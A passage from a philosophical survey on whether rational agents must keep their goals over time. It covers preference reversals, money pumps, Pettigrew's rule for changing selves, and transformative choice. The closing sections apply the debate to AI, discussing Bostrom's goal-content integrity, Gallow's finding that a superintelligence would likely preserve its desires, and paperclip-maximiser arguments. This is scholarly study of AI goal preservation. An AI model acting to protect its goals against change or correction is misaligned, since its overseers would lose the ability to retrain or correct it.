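Tenenbaum would probably disagree with them about Marian. According to Brunero, he holds that an agent is irrational if she knowingly fails to pursue any sufficient means to an end she is pursuing. That describes Marian on day one. The baker's case is vague, but Marian has one button and a fixed deadline, so we can say when she goes wrong.

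Tenenbaum does find a defect in Shifter. Her cowardice limits her ability to pursue whatever ends she might set herself, which he calls an instrumental vice. Someone with this vice falls short of ideal rationality even if she never does anything irrational. Paul doubts that he can keep such vices separate from irrationality. She points out that people can avoid every conflict between their ends and their actions by revising the ends, for example by lowering their standards or dropping a resolution whenever they are tempted. If a theory of instrumental rationality has to count these habits as faults, it must include more than a requirement to take the means to one's ends. It also risks violating Tenenbaum's own rule that such a theory should leave people as free as possible in choosing their ends. Paul sees this as a major reason for accepting norms of persistence. She adds that even if a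 strict norm against giving up is hard to justify in itself, following one may be the best way to get things done.

Tenenbaum (2023), in *Rational Powers in Interaction*, replies by comparing an instrumental vice to his odd way of holding a pen. He smudges everything with a fountain pen but writes perfectly well with most other pens, so his grip limits what he can write with but never makes him write badly as long as he avoids fountain pens. A vice likewise limits which ends someone can pursue but doesn't make any particular pursuit irrational. Tenenbaum also concedes that instrumental vices may be of little interest if instrumental rationality is the only kind. Southan and colleagues have in mind agents for whom it is the only kind, so the concession helps them. But a defender of goal preservation can still say that an *ideally* rational agent would not be a habitual Shifter, which gives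 some support to a claim about what rational agents tend to do.

Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, doubts that anyone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at some moment. She distinguishes what a person completes in a moment from what they are doing at that moment. Someone who has just turned on the oven may already be making a cake, even if the kitchen burns down a minute later. A would-be author who watches television every evening may already be frittering away her life, and if that is incompatible with writing her book, she is irrational now. Tenenbaum answers that frittering away one's life is more like killing someone than crossing a street. A person can be crossing a street without ever reaching the other side, but if a man doesn't die, nobody was killing him. If the author reforms and writes her book, she was not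 frittering away her life.

The dispute matters more for a goal that an agent keeps but neglects than for one it abandons. The author counts as irrationally frittering away her life only because she still wants to write the book. If she no longer wants to, both Andreou and Tenenbaum would need some other end that she frustrates by how she spends her evenings in order to call her irrational.

Tenenbaum and Andreou also disagree about when expensive changes of mind are irrational. Larry spends $200 on football equipment to become a professional player, then decides ten minutes later to be a stay-at-home father, for which he needs a $200 instructional DVD. He regards the two lives as incomparable, and a $200 difference would not make him prefer either one. Tenenbaum thinks Larry looks foolish but is not irrational unless repeated changes leave him without enough money by his own standards. Andreou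 finds this too lenient, because it would also be a failure if repeated changes took Larry's finances from good to merely satisfactory.

### Paying to switch and paying to switch back

A trader could deliberately exploit a fickle agent, whereas nobody set out to take Larry's $200. Suppose Ana owns painting A and would pay up to $3 to exchange it for painting B. A dealer makes the exchange for $1. Overnight her preference reverses by the same amount, and the dealer swaps the paintings back for another $1. She now has her original painting and $2 less. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, gives a version with a banana, an apple and two nickels. The preferences of Omohundro's driver form a cycle at a single time, but Ana's are consistent on each day, so the fault, if there is one, seems to lie in how her preferences on the two days fit together.

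Much depends on whether she saw the change coming. By her preferences on the first day, swapping gains her $2 if she keeps B and loses her $2 if she will swap back. If p is the probability that her preference will reverse, and having B for one night is worth nothing to her, the swap is worth

2(1 − p) − 2p = 2 − 4p dollars.

She should refuse the swap if a reversal is more likely than not. If she was sure of a reversal and swapped anyway, she made her mistake on the first day, and a synchronic norm is enough to explain it. If a reversal was unlikely, she made a reasonable bet and lost. Doody reaches the same threshold for a game-show contestant who puts a $50 voucher in the box with a beach holiday and then decides to go skiing.

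Doody suggests that the contestant still looks foolish, even though the bet was reasonable, because people are social creatures who want to be able to tell flattering but plausible stories about themselves. By taking the beach holiday, the contestant could have hidden the change of heart. On this account, the pressure to be consistent comes from a present desire, and an agent that did not care how its life story sounded would not feel it.

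In some cases foresight does not prevent the loss. Suppose a woman now thinks a hypothesis 75% likely if a test comes out positive, but will think it only 65% likely once she sees the positive result. Hedden describes bets a bookmaker could offer her before and after the test that would together gain her a cent or two but lose her $5, whatever happens. By her beliefs at each time, she does better to accept, whatever she does at the other time. Parfit's Russian nobleman, whose political donations at different ages cancel out, is in a similar position.

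Defenders of diachronic norms conclude that such a person must be irrational. Hedden answers that if the test is positive, her earlier and later selves are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Most people accept that two prisoners can end up there without either being irrational. Hedden argues that denying this for two stages of one person assumes the diachronic norm that the argument was supposed to establish. To the objection that people care about their future selves in a way that prisoners don't care about each other, he replies that this concern should already show up in their present preferences. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012), Hedden adds that the rational "ought" applies only to decisions a person can make now, not to sequences of actions that need the cooperation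 of later selves.

Decision theorists distinguish three ways of dealing with a change that one foresees. A *myopic* chooser does what it currently prefers and ignores the coming change. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what it will do later and picks the best option given that prediction. A *resolute* chooser makes a plan and carries it out even after its preferences have changed. If Ana is certain that her preference will reverse, she does as follows, with the painting she likes less on each day counted as worth $0 and the other as worth $3:

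| Type of chooser | What Ana does | Result by her first-day preferences | Result by her second-day preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Swaps, then swaps back | −$2 | $1 |
| Sophisticated | Keeps A | $0 | $3 |
| Resolute | Swaps and keeps B | $2 | −$1 |

Only the myopic chooser ends up with something worse than keeping A by both sets of preferences. Hedden's view of options leads to sophisticated choice. He considers a professor who would do best to accept an invitation to write an article and then write it, but who expects to procrastinate if she accepts. She ought to decline, because deciding now to write the article wouldn't ensure that she writes it. *Money Pump with Foresight* shows that reasoning backwards from one's later choices also stops the standard way of exploiting cyclic preferences, but doesn't stop a persistent enough exploiter.

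Resolute choice is the most serious problem of the three for the timing argument. If rationality required it, Ana would have to keep B on the second day even though she now prefers A, and an agent that had dropped a goal might have to continue pursuing it. Southan and colleagues would have to deny that rationality requires resolute choice. They have good grounds for denying it if rationality consists only in taking the means to one's current ends.

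But sophisticated choice doesn't favour them either. Suppose that on the first day Ana can pay to stop her preference from reversing. If she pays, she can swap A for B and keep it, which is worth $2 to her after the dealer's fee. If she doesn't, the best she can do is keep A and gain nothing. So a sophisticated Ana would pay up to $2 to go on preferring B. A myopic Ana would see no need to pay, and a resolute Ana would keep B even if her preference reversed. The sophisticated Ana has no obligation to follow her past preferences and will be free to ignore this one once it has gone, but she will pay to protect it while she has it.

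## Whether an agent should protect its present preferences

Ana would pay up to $2 to keep a preference because she judges the second day by what she wants on the first. Philosophers have asked whether people should do the same when they expect to lose an ideal or a way of life rather than a taste in paintings.

### Binding oneself against one's later values

Derek Parfit's nineteenth-century Russian nobleman is the best-known case. Pettigrew (2018) retells it in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, naming the nobleman Pyotr and his wife Anna. Pyotr is a young socialist who will inherit vast estates when his father dies, and he wants the peasants who farm the land to have it. He has watched other young socialists lose their ideals, so he signs a document that will transfer the land automatically and that only Anna can void. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to void it. Years later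 his father dies, and Pyotr, now thoroughly bourgeois, asks her to do so. Parfit expects us to agree that Anna should refuse. Since people can normally release others from promises made to them, he suggests that the older Pyotr is, in an ethically important sense, not the man she made the promise to.

The case makes it plausible that Pyotr *may* bind himself, but it gives much less support to the claim that he would be irrational not to. Southan and his co-authors can accept the first claim, since they grant that protecting a goal is usually instrumentally rational. If we would think less of Pyotr for not signing the document, that may be because giving the land to the peasants seems just, which is a judgement about his ends.

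Pyotr also doesn't try to remain a socialist. His document works whatever he later believes, so it is an ordinary means to a goal he has now, like Marian's paint. If he knew that only his signature would secure the land for the peasants and didn't sign, he would seem as irrational as the dying woman who never signs her will. Southan and colleagues could limit their exemption to cases where the means an agent neglects is keeping the goal itself. They would then have to explain why Pyotr must sign if only a signature would secure the land, but need not take a pill to stay a socialist if only the pill would secure it.

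Not every desire needs this kind of protection. Parfit distinguished desires that are conditional on their own persistence from those that are not. Pettigrew's character Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension now for a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety, and most people who like rollercoasters want to ride them only while they still like them. Ronya's goal of eating cake can easily be read the same way, which may be why her case seems so harmless. But Pyotr wants the peasants to have the land even if he stops wanting it. An agent has no reason to preserve a goal like Erik's for the goal's own sake, so how widely goal preservation holds depends partly on how many final goals are like Pyotr's.

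### What randomly chosen desires would favour

Gallow uses decision theory to defend a limited form of goal preservation. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and supposes that we know nothing about her desires. A function D assigns each possible world a number for how well it satisfies those desires, and we treat these numbers as random draws. He assumes that we expect the same satisfaction from every world, that the possible values lie symmetrically around that expectation, and that learning how much Sia likes one world gives us no information about how much she likes the others.

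On these assumptions, Gallow proves that in any one-off decision Sia is as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse. A bias can still appear when one choice leads to another. Suppose Sia can keep or change her desires before choosing between prizes *a* and *b*. If she changes them, her new desires will make her choose *a*.

If she cares only about the prizes, there is an even chance that she now prefers *a*, in which case it makes no difference whether she changes her desires. Otherwise she prefers *b* and does better to keep them. No desires about the prizes alone would make changing the better option. Gallow also lets her care about whether her desires change, so that she might positively want the change. She then does better to keep them if

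max[D(keep, *a*), D(keep, *b*)] > D(change, *a*).

The left-hand side is the higher of two random draws and the right-hand side is a single draw, so Sia is more than 50% likely to keep her desires. If all three numbers come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability that she keeps them is two-thirds. With n prizes it would be n/(n + 1), or about 91% for ten, as long as her new desires would still lead to one foreseeable prize.

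The bias can therefore be large in a particular decision, but we can't infer from this how large it is overall. Gallow knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions Sia might face, and claims only that in a great many of them she is more likely to preserve her desires than to change them. In some decisions, the best plan involves changing her desires. Suppose Sia wants only to press a left-hand button as often as possible. Pressing it will make her want only to press the right-hand one, and pressing that will make her want only to press the left-hand one again. If she insisted on preserving her goal, she could never press the button she wants to press. Gallow also warns against inferring that an agent will pursue something merely because having it would be useful. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, given what he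 would have to give up. Even so, he considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

The two-thirds probability also depends on Sia being a sophisticated chooser, who expects her later self to follow its new desires. If Sia were resolute, she could change her desires and still take *b*. That adds a fourth possible outcome, and if its value comes from the same distribution as the others, the probability of keeping her desires falls back to one half. Pyotr's document puts him in a similar position, because he can lose his ideals and still have the land transferred.

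Southan and colleagues would reject Gallow's assumption that Sia is rational only if she maximises expected utility by the desires she has when she chooses. If she prefers *b* and changes her desires, she will end up with *a*, which she now considers the worse prize. But she will want *a* by the time she takes it, so on their view she never fails at a goal she has. They can accept that Gallow's calculation shows how often keeping one's desires is the *better* option, but deny that keeping them is the only rational option. If agents usually take the better option, his result still supports a prediction about what they will tend to do.

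### Giving later values a say

Pyotr treats his later values as a threat. Thomas Nagel gave the future a larger role in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), arguing that reasons are timeless. If someone will have a reason to speak Italian next month, they have a reason to start learning it now, whether or not they want to. Nagel saw that changes of value are harder to deal with. A man of twenty who prizes risk and strong emotion may expect to prize security and status at thirty-five. If he is convinced the later values are worthless, he may refuse to give them any weight, but if he sees both sets as something like tastes, the later ones already give him reasons to act.

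Nagel and Southan both deny that only an agent's present desires matter. But on Nagel's view, if Marian will want to read on day two, she has a reason on day one to get a book. On Southan's timing argument she has no such reason, because means-rationality in his sense concerns only goals she already has.

Pettigrew turned the idea of counting later values into a decision rule. He had struggled for years over whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. In a later article, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he explains that someone in this position should regard themselves as a collective of selves with different values. If U₁, …, Uₙ are the utility functions of a person's past, present and future selves, the value of an act a is

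V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × [α₁U₁(a, s) + … + αₙUₙ(a, s)].

Here s ranges over the possible states of the world, including how the person's values will develop, and P(s | a) is the person's present confidence in s on the supposition that they do a. The weights α₁, …, αₙ lie between 0 and 1, add up to 1, and may differ from state to state. Pettigrew averages the utilities but uses only present beliefs. All the selves want their beliefs to be true, so none of them can complain if the person acts on the best present estimate of the truth, but they could complain if the person simply imposed present values on them.

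One of Pettigrew's examples is Aneri, who has to choose between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. Police work would frustrate her as she is now, because it leaves little room for self-direction, but she knows that people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. Suppose her past and present selves value a police career at 2, the self she would become in the police would value it at 18, and all her selves would value a conservation career at 6. If the weight of her future police self is α, then

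V(police) = 2(1 − α) + 18α = 2 + 16α and V(conservation) = 6.

She should join the police if α is greater than one quarter. If α is 0.2, police work scores 5.2 and she should turn it down, but if α is one-third, it scores about 7.3 and she should take it.

One objection is that people could do well by this rule if they adopted whatever values the world already satisfies. Someone who hates oppression could stop minding it instead of trying to reduce it. Pettigrew answers that we should give less weight to selves whose values are far from our present ones, and he thinks Parfit's nobleman supports this. He applies the idea to Fernando, who can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity but expects to want the money back when he retires. The more extreme the older Fernando's wishes become, the further they are from his present values and the less weight they get. This addresses the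 worry that a sufficiently intense wish would outweigh everything else.

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that a theory that leaves the weights so open can't determine what Fernando should do. Pettigrew answers that rationality imposes few absolute limits on the weights, but some weights are more reasonable than others. In Burri's reversed example, Fernanda would now like to spend a tenth of her retirement savings on quirky portraits, but expects to prefer charity when she retires. If closeness to her present values determines the weights, she should commit herself to the portraits. But one might reasonably think that her later values are better and deserve more weight, which the theory also allows. So people can use the formula to combine their judgements about the weights, but they have to make most of those judgements on other grounds.

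Because Pettigrew allows so many weights, he agrees with Southan and colleagues that a person can rationally let their present values go, but they disagree about when. Marian values the blue wall at 10, and if she doesn't press the button she will come to value a day's reading at 12 or at 6. Pressing scores 10 on any weighting, because her present and later selves will then both value the wall at 10. Not pressing scores 12α or 6α, where α is the weight given to her later self. So on Pettigrew's view, if she will come to love reading (12), she may let the goal go only if α is at least five-sixths. If she will merely come to like it (6), she may not let the goal go on any weighting. On the timing argument, she may let it go in both cases.

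### Choosing to become someone else

Pettigrew's rule requires Aneri to estimate how much she would value police work once it had changed her. L. A. Paul (not the Paul who commented on Tenenbaum) doubts that people can do this for some of their most important choices. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that having a first child can teach people something they could not have learned any other way. It can also be what she calls personally transformative, which Pettigrew defines as changing our values. Prospective parents therefore can't decide by imagining what parenthood would be like for them. Paul suggests that they might instead ask whether they want to discover who they would become. If they do, the change serves an end they already have, as in Bostrom's exceptions. Southan and colleagues would not require them to have such an end.

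Pettigrew uses the case of Deborah to test whether it is enough that the parents will be glad afterwards. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and be glad that she went ahead. This seems a terrible reason for going ahead, and Pettigrew thinks that is because it leaves out what she values now. Southan and colleagues say that an agent who drops a goal neglects no required means. Their timing argument doesn't depend on the agent's later approval making it a good idea to drop the goal.

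Edna Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) comes closer to their view. It discusses choices that people make knowingly, can't easily reverse, and expect to transform their core beliefs and desires, such as emigrating or converting to a religion. A person would judge such a choice by different standards before and after the change, and Ullmann-Margalit doubted that either set of standards could show the choice to be rational. She called making one "opting", to distinguish it from choosing for reasons. Southan and colleagues also deny that a change of goal is irrational just because it is bad by the standards of the old goal. But Ullmann-Margalit's doubts concern rare and momentous decisions, whereas the timing argument applies just as well to Ronya and her cake.

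Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people can acquire new values rationally. Someone who takes a music class to learn to appreciate classical music doesn't yet value it as a music lover does, but has some sense that it is valuable. The student works towards a better grasp of that value, and the reasons for doing so become clearer along the way. Callard treats this as a long process, not a single decision by an old self on behalf of a new one.

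Of these three, only Callard describes a change that is ends-rational throughout, because the student adopts the new end in response to its value, even if the student perceives that value only dimly. The parents in Paul's example may have a good reason to undergo the experience, but the new values it causes need not be a response to reasons. Ullmann-Margalit's opting lacks sufficient reasons by definition. According to the timing argument, an agent without any capacity for ends-rationality may also abandon a goal, so a machine may stop counting sand without aspiring to anything better.

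### Whether an artificial agent could revise its final goals

Some philosophers think that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be ends-rational. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls the opposing case "the finality argument". According to this argument, the reasoning behind Bostrom's goal-content integrity implies that a rational agent will never change its final goal. Totschnig replies that the argument wrongly separates what an agent wants from how it understands the world.

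His first point is that the meaning of a goal can become unclear. A machine that has to maximise paperclips must decide whether a bent piece of wire still counts as one when there is no paper left to clip and nobody left to clip it. Technical definitions don't remove the problem, because they rest on theories that may turn out to be wrong. We would hardly know how to pursue a goal that mentioned phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning things released. So a machine's conduct may change drastically as it learns, even if the wording of its goal stays the same. But a machine that reinterprets its goal may still be trying to achieve it, so a defender of goal preservation could accept the whole argument.

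Totschnig's second, more ambitious claim is that a general intelligence would understand that a goal has force only if some higher value supports it, and would adopt only goals that seem valid by the values it recognises. This credits the machine with ends-rationality, which a defender of goal preservation cannot assume under the orthogonality thesis. One could also say that if the higher values ultimately move the machine, they were its final goals all along. Southan and colleagues avoid both difficulties but establish less. Totschnig concludes that we can be sure a general AI would not pursue just any goal we gave it, whereas they conclude only that it could give up such a goal without being instrumentally irrational.

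In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, Dennis (2020) replies to Totschnig as a computer scientist. She agrees that AI systems may change their goals, but for more mundane reasons. No agent has a perfect model of the world, so one that would never knowingly alter its utility function might still do so by mistake. An agent short of time or memory may also settle for a good enough action, and might deliberately choose one that changes its goals. She doubts, however, that full autonomy requires changeable goals. A machine with the fixed aim of serving humanity could take up making paperclips and stop once there were enough, and most people would probably call it autonomous.

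The timing argument concerns deliberate changes of preference, not mistaken ones. Dennis's second kind of agent is therefore more relevant, because it can deliberately give up a goal without maximising anything. But it may do so only if it expects the result to be good enough by its present goal. Southan and colleagues would permit the change even if the result were very bad by that standard.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström 2021) defends the claim that Totschnig attacks. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon had argued that a superintelligence able to reason about ethics would see that it should not kill everyone to make paperclips. Häggström accepts that the machine could reflect on its goal, but argues that while it still wants paperclips, it would judge whether keeping that goal or switching to another, such as preserving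 ecosystems, would lead to more paperclips. Usually, keeping the goal would. An exception would be if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it could find unless the machine switched goals, and promised to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine did.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its obsession and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been simply to maximise paperclips. It must have been something like maximising paperclips until a worthier goal came along. This resembles the reply that an agent content to lose a goal never really had it. Häggström concedes that his defence could fail if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover, and if discovering them compels the agent to act on them. A machine might then start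 with the plain goal of making paperclips and still give it up. He also admits that his answer to Lindenfors is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the theory he is defending.

Southan and colleagues can make the circularity objection without relying on moral truths. If a machine that switches goals never had the original goal, then goal preservation is true by definition, as it was for the critics who made it part of having a goal. If Häggström instead says that a rational agent must do whatever leads to the most paperclips while that is its goal, he needs the same maximising assumption as Gallow.
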